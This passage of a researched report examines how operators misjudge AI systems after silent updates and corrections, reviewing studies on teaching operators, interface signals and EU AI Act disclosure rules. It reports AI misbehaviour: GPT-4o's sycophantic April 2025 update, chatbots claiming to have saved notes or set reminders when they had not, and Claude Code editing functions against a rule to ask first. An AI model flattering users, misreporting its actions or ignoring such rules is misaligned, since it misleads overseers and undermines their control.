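The next upgrade, to Sol, lowered the average instruction-following score by 3.9 points. Nearly all of this drop disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person reading Sol's answers might therefore notice nothing wrong, while a program that expects an exact format could fail.

These percentages are probably higher than an operator would see in everyday work. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models succeeded only some of the time, because a change wouldn't show up on questions that every model always gets right. A worse answer also surprises an operator only if they had learned to trust the system on that kind of question.

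The operator's prompt can affect how disruptive an upgrade is. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It counted a regression whenever the old version had agreed with a human judge and the new one did not. In the upgrade from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

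### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

Providers don't always understand an update before they release it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users, for instance by endorsing their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions. Users complained on social media. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

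OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a *reward signal*, a score that training uses to make some responses more likely and others less. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

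Like Cursor's Composer, the model learned from many users at once, and it seems to have learned partly to agree with people. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much the clicks contributed compared with the other changes.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It had also expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it, and its release notes described the changes in too little detail.

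This kind of change is hard for an operator to spot. For example, a manager who asks ChatGPT to criticise draft plans may have learned that it usually objects to weak ones. If it suddenly approves more plans, the manager may conclude that the plans have improved, or that ChatGPT has learned what the company wants.

### Three changes at once

Coding agents had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

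- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Users were told about this in the product, but many found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the product kept clearing it for the rest of the session, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
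- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not reproduce the faults in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. Anthropic says users helped find the faults by sending feedback through the product or posting reproducible examples online.

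All three changes were to the software around the language model, so the agent behaved differently even though the model's weights stayed the same. A developer who corrected the agent and then watched it repeat itself might have thought it had failed to learn and blamed its memory in general, when the cause was a bug that Anthropic fixed about two weeks later.

### How operators explain a regression

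After an update, operators can usually see only the new behaviour, not the reason for it. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls this problem *update opacity* and says that even experts can't tell from inspecting a system why its current version gives a different answer from the previous one. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The new diagnosis could be a correction, or it could be a new mistake and therefore a *regression*, which is something that gets worse after an update. A tired doctor might accept it only because it comes from the latest version.

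In *FSD Beta 10.69*, a discussion on the Tesla Motors Club forum, Tesla owners tried to explain regressions. One asked why the car sometimes handled situations worse after an update and then seemed to improve: "Is this resetting/zeroing out fleet learning??" *Fleet learning* is Tesla's use of data from customers' cars to train its software. The owner seems to have thought that an update could erase what the cars had learned and that they would then learn it again.

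Other owners had different theories. One guessed that Tesla tested new versions mainly on Californian roads and so missed problems elsewhere. Another thought that regressions appeared when Tesla replaced hand-written code with a neural network that needed more data. When someone said that individual cars don't learn, another owner doubted it, partly because the car seemed to drive differently from day to day.

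The theories lead to different predictions. If an update has wiped what the fleet learned, the car should improve as people drive it, and a driver might tolerate an error for a while. If the new version is worse at a certain turn, it will stay worse until Tesla changes it. One owner had in effect tested this at a difficult junction, and started making the turn manually after about ten attempts with no sign of improvement.

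Another owner said that regressions faded after a week or so, or that "I get used to them". A fault that disappears and a driver who adapts to it have very different implications for safety, but they can feel much the same to the driver. The discussion illustrates how people reason about updates, but only a few enthusiasts took part, so it can't show how common any of these theories is.

Experienced users of other products also guess wrong. One user investigated Claude Code in detail and suspected a change that hid the model's reasoning from the screen. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning.

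### How professionals respond

Recent research on professionals mostly covers obvious changes, such as the removal of a model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign against the loss of GPT-4o. About 13% of the posts showed that the writer depended on the model for practical purposes such as work. Some professionals had built their working methods around GPT-4o and found its successor unreliable for complex tasks and less creative. People who adapted easily had little reason to join the campaign, so the posts don't show how professionals in general reacted.

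In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined code changes in public software projects that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of moves away from a retired model came after the provider had shut it down, even though providers had published the shutdown dates. Not all of these projects had broken, since some were no longer in active use.

When developers did switch, about 93% changed only the model's name in the code. Only 4.5% of the descriptions they wrote for these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Some probably tested the new model without saying so, but many seem to have assumed that it would work like the old one.

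Even a complete shutdown can go unnoticed if the software hides the failure. One application that identified dog breeds kept running after its model had been shut down, but answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An update that changes only some answers is even harder to detect. When providers make *silent updates*, which they don't disclose, operators also don't know the date on which answers may have changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only two of nine providers published a central list showing which version each general model name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions, though it recorded upgrades in a changelog.

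Developers who have been through one retirement don't seem more likely to make changes before the shutdown the next time. Kim found 85 projects that had faced at least two retirements. In both the first and the later ones, 73% of the changes came after the shutdown, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

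## Teaching operators how the system works

An obvious remedy for operators' mistaken beliefs about an AI system is to teach them how it works. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends this, on the grounds that people who understand a system and its limits can decide better when to rely on it. Researchers have shown several times that a short lesson improves understanding, but they have found much less evidence that it helps people supervise the system better.

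### A music recommender that responds to corrections

For *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair and let 62 people use it for five days. Listeners could rate a song, say it was too mellow, or add a guideline such as a preference for garage rock. AuPair changed what it played in response, so understanding the system included knowing what effect a correction would have.

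Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use AuPair. About half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it used descriptive words to judge that two artists were similar and where it found those words. All the listeners then answered six questions about which of four actions would best achieve a given goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. People who had heard the explanation scored higher both straight after the tutorial and five days later.

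Over five days of using AuPair, the test scores of people who had not heard the explanation did not change significantly, but their average confidence that they understood the system rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. That was about as confident as the people who had heard the explanation. Operators who have to work out for themselves where their corrections go may likewise become more confident in a theory without making it more accurate.

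The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. People who had heard the explanation were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists. People whose test scores improved more between the first day and the last tended to be more satisfied, but this relationship narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). They also tended to think that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's answers. The improvement also happened after the tutorial, so it wasn't a direct effect of the explanation.

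The explanation may have had a broader benefit. Of the 30 people who heard it, 22 became more confident about solving problems with unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't hear it. But AuPair required little oversight, because a listener notices a bad song at once and is the only judge of whether it is bad. Operators of other systems often have to look for errors.

### More understanding, more errors

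In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one in up to 20 minutes. Whenever a participant pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model produced the suggestions, how the software filtered them, and how the text already in the letter influenced them. People who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked.

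The researchers expected the people who saw the longer video to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write cleaner letters. Instead, their letters contained more errors for their length, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The gap between the two groups' averages was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). If the error rates followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of the people who saw the longer video had a higher error rate than the average person who saw the shorter one. The two groups' letters did not differ significantly in relevance, clarity or tone.

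Rismani and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of the assistant's logs to find out where the extra errors came from. People who had seen the longer video accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Flawed suggestions also made up a larger share of the suggestions they accepted, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been *overtrust*, meaning that people relied on the assistant more than its quality justified. Learning how it worked may have made it seem more competent. People who saw the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers asked about ease of use, quality and control but not trust itself, so they offer overtrust only as a plausible interpretation.

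Other explanations are possible. People who understood the assistant may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling, as Rismani and colleagues also suggest. They may have been more tired after the longer video. They may also have been misled by the video's description of the software, which included a filter that ran before suggestions were displayed. A viewer could reasonably have assumed that this filter checked quality, but it removed only duplicates and blocked content, and the researchers planted the mistakes afterwards.

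There are several reasons not to read too much into this result:

- Each group had only 24 people, and the researchers made about 14 main comparisons. If these were independent, there would be roughly an even chance of at least one false positive.
- A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way. Flawed suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by people with the basic description, but only 11% for people with the fuller one.
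- Sixteen of the 24 people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the longer one. The researchers found no sign that this explained the flawed suggestions people accepted, but they did not report the same check for errors in the finished letters.

The experiment is therefore evidence that explanations don't reliably improve oversight, since people who understood the assistant better were no better at catching its mistakes. It doesn't establish that explanations make oversight worse.

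Neither video covered whether the assistant learns from use. The longer one explained how a person's text and instructions shaped the next suggestion, but not whether the assistant would remember a rejected suggestion. Telling operators that a correction is lost when the session ends gives them a specific reason to check the next job. A general account of how language models produce text doesn't give them that reason, so the two kinds of lesson could have different effects.

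### Training a small language model

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a first-year computing course at a Finnish university in which students trained miniature language models in their web browsers as homework. They chose a collection of texts, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the model's output change from random characters to increasingly coherent text within minutes.

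Before and after the exercise, the students explained in writing why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text. Across 162 pairs of answers, mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10, while mentions of training data as the cause rose from 20 to 62. The misconceptions included the ideas that the model had failed to find something on the web and that it had mistranslated English results into Finnish.

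The belief that a web search failed resembles the database theory that was so common in the Searchlight poll. This belief is sometimes right, because many chatbots now search the web, but it is wrong about the language model itself.

The exercise had no control group, and students answered the same questions twice. They may have mentioned training data because they had just worked with it for homework. Many wrote that there was too little data or that training had been too short. This explains the failures of a model trained for a few minutes in a browser better than those of a commercial one. Pope and Tedre also didn't observe whether students checked an AI system's answers more carefully afterwards.

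The exercise could weaken or strengthen the belief that a model learns while in use. Students see that training is a separate step that someone has to start, which might help them understand why correcting a model in a chat doesn't change it. But they also see a model improve within minutes on text they have chosen, and might conclude that ChatGPT learns from their chats in the same way.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher on average than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Their trust in AI fell by about as much as the control group's. Self-ratings are weak evidence of knowledge, as the Rutgers survey showed.

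### Where the system fails

Another approach is to tell people which cases the system tends to get wrong, without explaining how it works. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) with 225 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked without AI and some saw an AI system's answers. Others saw the same answers with a warning on the types of case where the AI did badly, for example that it was right on only 20% of them. The researchers had scripted the AI to get 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 3 of the 10 cases covered by the warnings.

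On the review and bird tasks, workers who saw the warnings were more accurate than workers without AI. On satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without AI, the difference was not significant. The warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks.

The warnings did help with two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without AI, because they followed its mistakes. People who also saw the warnings avoided this problem.

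In the fake-review task, the warnings did not improve accuracy on the reviews they described. This is odd, because the task had only two possible answers. Anyone who believed the AI was right 20% of the time could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do with the warning. An operator told that an agent "may not retain corrections" could have the same difficulty, and might do better if told to check the folder at the start of each new session.

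Part of the benefit came from people relying more on the AI where there was no warning. This was sensible in the experiment, since the AI was 95% accurate on those cases. At work, however, a list of known faults may be incomplete or outdated, and operators could then assume that they needn't check a case because it has no warning. Cabrera and colleagues recommend revising the descriptions whenever the model changes.

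Their warnings appeared beside each case, so they were more like on-screen notices than training. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people the patterns before the real task. An algorithm searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. People then went through these groups in a practice session.

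The session helped people spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Those who took it were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for people who used the AI without the session. They also took less time per image, 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time, so people without the session did slightly worse than if they had always accepted its answer.

The improvement in accuracy was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, with about 50 people in each group. Accuracy rose to 80.4% with a shorter session that used another method to find the groups of cases, but that increase could have been due to chance.

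On multiple-choice questions, a similar session made no difference (74.4% with it and 75.0% without). The AI in that task, GPT-3.5, was much better than people working alone, and its short explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people may have had less to learn from the session. In both tasks, everyone first saw a summary of the AI's performance, so the experiments tested what practice adds to that summary.

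Training could take the same approach to mistakes that recur after a correction. Operators might learn that an agent usually follows a correction for the rest of the session but often repeats the mistake in the next one. They could use that rule without knowing anything about weight updates.

### Testing other users' claims

Operators also learn from colleagues, who may be wrong. *Evaluating What Others Say* (Do, Brachman and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people benefit from testing other users' claims about a system. The study involved 39 online workers and a system that turns a sentence into an automated workflow, such as sending a Slack message whenever someone reports an incident. Earlier users had left comments on how the system worked, and some were wrong. For example, one user thought it worked best with sentences in the passive voice.

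Fifteen workers read three of these comments and could test each one by typing three sentences of their own. Another 11 only read and judged the comments. The other 13 saw no comments but practised producing workflows.

Testing improved people's understanding. Their average score on a questionnaire about the system's behaviour rose from 4.51 to 4.99 out of 7, while the average for people who only read the comments fell slightly, from 4.83 to 4.66. Scores improved most clearly on questions about what information the system had, such as which words it recognised.

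However, testing did not make people significantly better at telling right claims from wrong ones. Only four of the 15 people who tested claims changed any judgements, although average confidence in those judgements rose from 5.3 to 6.0 out of 7. Of the 26 people who judged comments, 18 got at least one wrong. In a final task, 80% of those who had tested claims succeeded, compared with 64% of those who had only read them and 54% of those who had seen none. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

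Do and colleagues suggest that some people tried only examples that fitted the claim. An operator testing whether an agent learns from corrections could easily do the same by repeating the job in the same conversation. A fair test has to use a new session.

One success in a new session is also weak evidence that an agent has learned. In the PRECEPT experiment, agents that had never fixed a vulnerability still avoided it in 72.5% of runs. At that rate, an operator would need ten clean runs in a row to bring the chance of an agent passing by luck below 5%. Few operators have time for that, but a deployer could do the ten runs once for all of them.

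### Practice at checking

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained language models to pupils, including why a fluent answer can be wrong. The pupils then practised predicting whether a question would get a useful answer, judging the reply and asking again if necessary.

Two days later, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this. Pupils from the workshop used the poor questions less often (52% of the time, against 67%). When they did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils.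 Their final answers were also slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

These are changes in what pupils did, so the study is more informative than a test of knowledge. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the later session, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also combined explanation with practice, so the study can't show which mattered. However, Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru in which, according to its title, a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

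The pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, including their trust in ChatGPT and their knowledge of its limits, had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems. A deployer that judges its training by asking operators how well they understand the system could therefore badly misjudge its effect.

Professionals with much longer training still follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did.

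Half of the doctors received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

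Training can also improve the advice people receive, but it doesn't fully protect them from errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness in a survival scenario, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Training people to prompt the assistant improved its advice because the assistant copied their mistaken rankings less often, but errors from the conversation still spread.

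Feedback on one's own checking may be more useful, as it seemed to be in the silent-defect experiment.

### Which kind of teaching works

| Teaching | Effect on understanding | Effect on behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the system works | Better test answers (Kulesza and colleagues; Rismani and colleagues) and fewer misconceptions (Pope and Tedre) | More errors in letters (Rismani and colleagues); no measure of oversight in the other two studies |
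| Where the system fails | Little direct evidence | Better decisions about traffic lights (Mozannar and colleagues) and woodpeckers (Cabrera and colleagues), but not in every task |
| Testing claims about the system | Better questionnaire answers (Do and colleagues) | No significant change in task success |
| Explanation with practice at checking | Little change in self-ratings | More follow-up questions and fewer poor questions to the chatbot (Clerc and colleagues) |

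Teaching people when the system tends to fail has the best evidence of improving their decisions, though the results depend heavily on the task. It probably helps because it tells them which outputs to doubt, which people taught only how the system works have to figure out themselves. Practice at checking outputs looks promising, but no study reviewed here compared it with an explanation alone. Most of the evidence on teaching only how the system works comes from test answers.

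Knowing the mechanism could still help operators when circumstances change, for example when they move to a computer that doesn't have the agent's notes. The experiments on failure patterns didn't test people in new circumstances, so they may understate the value of explaining the mechanism.

A short exercise could show operators whether an agent learns from corrections on the job. A trainer would give them an agent that leaves debug files behind. The operators would correct it, then start a new session with a similar job. They would check whether the agent had left debug files behind again and whether it had saved the correction in its notes. They would then repeat the exercise with the rule in the project's instruction file. The exercise might take half an hour, and the deployer would need to update it whenever the provider changed how the agent's memory works.

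Nobody seems to have tested such an exercise. A good trial would compare it with a written explanation of the same facts and count how often operators still opened the folder a month later.

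## Interface signals and disclosure rules

An operator who learned in a training course that an agent forgets corrections may not remember this a month later, when deciding whether to open the project folder. The product could remind the operator at that moment, for example by listing the agent's saved notes or stating how long a correction will last. A provider can update such a message in the same release that changes the memory feature, whereas a training course soon goes out of date. But a badly worded message can create the mistaken belief it was meant to correct.

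### A list of what the product remembers

A visible list of saved notes can correct both the belief that an agent remembers every correction and the belief that it remembers nothing. An operator may look for a correction about debug files and find that it isn't there, or may find a rule from three months ago that explains the agent's odd behaviour.

The second operator also needs a way to change the list. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* recommends letting people erase or update their earlier feedback, or reset the system to its default. People may not think to look for old rules, so a product could also prompt people to review them. One design pattern in Microsoft's *Convey the consequences of user actions* is to remind people of the continuing effects of a past action and ask them to reconfirm it.

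A list of stored memories would have helped the *MemoSync* developers who asked an agent to recite its memory, but the agent may not have read everything on the list. Claude Code, for example, loads only the start of a long notes file, so an operator could see a rule on line 900 that the agent hasn't read.

Showing which notes the agent is using for the current job would be more useful. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes an experimental coding agent that does this. In the demonstration, the second session began with a line stating that Hedwig had reused earlier permission to read two files. The line also gave the number of past approvals and denials and quoted the guidance from the first session. A developer who sees this knows that the guidance reached the agent, but can't be sure the agent will follow it.

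### Telling the operator what a correction will change

Google and Microsoft advise designers to tell people what their feedback will do. One of Microsoft's 18 guidelines for AI products (2019) is to convey the consequences of users' actions. *Pattern 16B* adds that the message should be as specific as possible and make clear whether the action affects one user or everyone. *Pattern 16A* recommends explaining the consequences before the person acts if they are serious or hard to undo. For instance, a developer should be told before adding a rule to a shared instruction file that it will also affect colleagues' agents.

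Google PAIR gives five sample messages for a running app, ranging from a simple thank-you to a notice that the recommendations have already changed. One message says the runner's future recommendations will improve but doesn't say how. Another says the next recommended run won't include hills, which the runner can check the next time they open the app.

For the developer's correction about debug files, specific messages might look like these invented examples:

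| Where the correction went | What the product could display |
| --- | --- |
| Current session only | "Applies until this session ends. Not saved." |
| Saved note | "Saved on this computer for this project: delete temporary files before finishing. The agent may not always follow this." |
| Shared instruction file | "Added to the project's instructions. Colleagues' agents will read it once they have the new file." |
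| Feedback button | "Sent to the provider. The agent you are using has not changed." |
| Automatic command | "The product will now delete temporary files after every job." |

A message that reads only "Memory updated" leaves out what the product saved and when it will apply. An operator could easily take it to mean the problem is fixed, but Zhou and colleagues found that agents often break saved rules.

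Displaying the note's text would also help operators spot notes that are too narrow, like many of those in the PRECEPT experiment. A developer who saw "remove debug_test.py" could replace it with a more general rule. Similarly, when a developer adds a rule in plain language, Hedwig shows how it has interpreted the rule and asks for confirmation before saving it. The developer can see whether the software will enforce the rule or the language model will only read it.

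The message confirming that a note was saved should come from the software that saves it, because a language model can write "I've saved that" when it has saved nothing. The WildChat chatbot similarly wrote that it had set a reminder when it hadn't.

Some of Google's advice could encourage a mistaken belief that a system learns. Google PAIR's template for introducing a product to new users says that the product will become more relevant to them over time and that they can help it improve. The same chapter points out that people find failures more forgivable if they think the system learns from them. This advice is fine for a music app that adapts, but with a coding agent whose memory is off, it would encourage developers to forgive errors that will recur.

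Google PAIR's chapter on feedback warns that a "show less of this" button may only filter what appears on the screen, without affecting later recommendations. People who expect the system to adapt can become confused and frustrated. Google is mainly concerned with this disappointment, but the greater danger for operators is that they stop checking the system and so don't notice that it hasn't adapted.

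It is hard to know how well such messages work. Google bases its guidebook partly on dozens of internal user studies but keeps the details private. Microsoft describes its two patterns without reporting any experiments.

Honeycutt and colleagues' 2026 experiments came closest to testing the effect of telling people that a system does not learn. Participants who were told that responses were only for quality control did not differ significantly in their trust in the face detector, and people who had no reason to think the text classifier was learning still thought it was improving.

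One sentence at the start of a task may therefore be too weak to stop people from seeing improvement that isn't there. But the researchers never said outright that the system would not learn, and didn't repeat the message after each correction. A message that appears just after a correction, when the operator is wondering whether it worked, might be more effective.

### Announcing updates

An update notice corrects the belief that a system is unchanged. It can also stop operators from crediting their own corrections for an improvement that the provider made. Microsoft's *Guideline 18* advises designers to announce major model updates so that people can adjust their expectations, and notes that an update can make some things worse even if performance improves overall. Google PAIR suggests "re-boarding" people, or introducing them to a feature again, when the feature has changed enough for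 them to notice.

That threshold is too high for oversight, because operators most need to hear about changes they wouldn't notice. The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example had no way to see that the new version made mistakes about elderly patients. A truthful announcement that accuracy had risen from 95% to 98% might have led her to check those patients even less.

A better update notice would give separate accuracy figures for the patient groups that a clinician handles differently. Suppose 400 of her 1,000 patients are elderly. If the old version was right about all 400 and the new one is wrong about 20, accuracy for elderly patients has fallen from 100% to 95%, and she should start checking predictions for them again.

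A provider can disclose only the problems it knows about. OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy in its April 2025 update, and Anthropic did not know about the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. Even so, the date of an update is useful by itself because operators can compare it with the date an error appeared or stopped.

Providers could also send so many notices that nobody reads them. Cursor, for example, could in principle release several versions of Composer a day. Such a product might show a version number beside each piece of work and save prominent notices for updates that introduced new errors. Developers could then check the version whenever something seemed different. Designers can address the underlying problem by limiting disruptive changes, as Microsoft's Guideline 14 recommends.

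### A record of repeated errors

An operator who wrongly believes a correction worked could discover the mistake from a record of what happened next. For example, the record might show that on 3 March the developer corrected the agent about debug files, then found more on 5 and 12 March.

Microsoft's design guidelines include patterns for reporting how well a system performs and for alerting people when its performance is low. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure* suggests asking for feedback when someone repeatedly rejects an AI system's output. An operator would learn from these signals that the system is performing poorly, but not whether a particular correction had any effect.

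Regular scores corrected people's estimates fairly quickly in Kelly and colleagues' trivia study, but more slowly in Biswas and colleagues' delegation experiment. An error record would probably help too, though neither study tested one.

A record of errors can also make a system look better than it is, because it contains only the errors that someone found. Suppose an agent prepares 200 invoices a week and 5% of them contain errors. An operator who checks them all and catches 80% of the errors will record about eight a week. If the operator cuts back to checking 20 invoices, the record will show less than one error a week, and a chart of these numbers would look as if the agent had learned.

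The record should therefore show errors found per invoice checked, which is 4% in both cases. This is still below the true rate of 5% because the operator misses some errors. Google PAIR calls mistakes that neither the user nor the system detects "background errors", and recommends a separate quality assurance process to find them. In an office, a colleague could recheck a few of the invoices the operator has passed.

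The software also has to recognise when an agent repeats a mistake. If the software compared only file names, an agent that left debug_test.py behind on Monday and temp_output.txt on Tuesday would appear to have learned not to leave files behind.

### Check-ins set by risk

The signals described so far are meant to change what the operator believes. A check-in, where the agent pauses to ask for approval, can protect the work even if the operator's belief stays wrong. If an agent must ask before every change to a firm's payment code, the developer's mistaken belief that it has learned to handle payments matters less.

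Asking for approval of every action may not work well, since Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command after answering many requests. Hedwig is an attempt to ask less often and at better moments.

Before building their system, Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 developers who used coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13 developers) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). Nine worried about agents working from outdated or incorrect context. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The published results don't cover what these developers thought agents learned from corrections.

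Hedwig stores a developer's instructions in two ways. The software enforces hard constraints, such as never writing to a certain folder, whatever the language model proposes. Softer guidance, such as reusing existing code where possible, is text that the model reads when relevant to the task.

A small statistical model then scores each action the agent proposes, using 13 features that include the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has rejected similar actions. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead without comment, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but were marked for later inspection. For actions below 0.20, Hedwig stopped to get the developer's decision. Each decision adjusts the statistical model, so after three rejected changes to one file, later changes to that file will score lower.

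A developer who believes that Hedwig learns from corrections is right, even though the language model inside it stays the same. But much of what it learns is when to ask questions, so a developer could mistake fewer questions for better code.

To test Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one. They gave Hedwig 20 decisions by each developer, repeated three times, and put similar preferences into Claude Code's instruction file as written rules. Hedwig and Claude Code then did two small programming tasks involving 11 edits. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which edits each developer would want to approve.

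| Invented developer | Edits that needed a check-in | Hedwig | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 4 | 6 check-ins, including all 4 | 2 check-ins, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 check-ins | 0 check-ins |

Claude Code changed the inputs of two functions even though its instructions required it to ask first. This is another case of an agent breaking a stored rule, and it supports having software enforce the most important rules. Claude Code also allows this through hooks, but someone has to write them for each project.

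The comparison can show little more than that, because each agent ran only once under each condition, and Hedwig started with a history of decisions while Claude Code had none. Shukla and colleagues also left out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts and describe the evaluation as illustrative. They have not run a user study, so nobody knows whether Hedwig helps real developers catch more errors.

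A more basic problem is that Hedwig treats approval as a sign of trust. In the test, it relaxed some of its check-ins when the approval rate was 90% or more. Claude Code users approve 97% of ordinary permission requests, so many might soon qualify for fewer check-ins, whether or not they had read what they approved. An operator who approves everything because they think the agent has learned would lead Hedwig to ask less, and so lose chances to discover the mistake.

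Hedwig has some protection against this. It also records how carefully developers review changes, and frequent approvals alone don't relax its check-ins for security-sensitive files. Developers can withdraw their trust for a single topic without deleting everything else Hedwig has stored.

Developers can also inspect the weights in the statistical model, but these are easy to misread. In one illustration, the cautious developer's history raised the weight on risky types of change. Under the paper's definitions, a higher weight makes automatic approval more likely, which this developer would not want. The description may contain a mistake, or other weights may offset this one. A plain sentence such as "Hedwig will ask before changing this file" would probably serve most developers better.

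### What the EU AI Act requires

Providers choose whether to offer any of these signals, but the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to disclose certain facts to deployers in instructions for use. The EU postponed this requirement, along with other high-risk rules, until at least December 2027. The postponement came into force six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

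Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must cover the system's limitations, expected accuracy, human oversight measures, and maintenance, including software updates. They must also describe any changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of its first conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

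The provider has to describe the changes it has planned, so a hospital might learn from these instructions that its X-ray software will retrain on new images every three months. But nothing on the list specifically requires the provider to rule out changes that operators wrongly expect, for example by saying that a radiologist's "disagree" click doesn't change the software.

The Act's preamble, which helps to interpret the law but is not itself binding, is slightly more relevant. In the passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the instructions should cover circumstances that can lead to risks, including "deployer action that may influence system behaviour and performance". This could apply to a correction that changes the system, such as one that puts a bad rule in a shared memory, but it is harder to apply to a correction that has no effect.

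The best legal argument for telling operators plainly whether a system learns from their corrections probably rests on the human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If radiologists count on their corrections to prevent repeated errors, the software's inability to retain those corrections is arguably a relevant limitation.

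This is only one possible reading, and the Act requires such measures "as appropriate and proportionate". Technical standards could settle the question by specifying what overseers need to know, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

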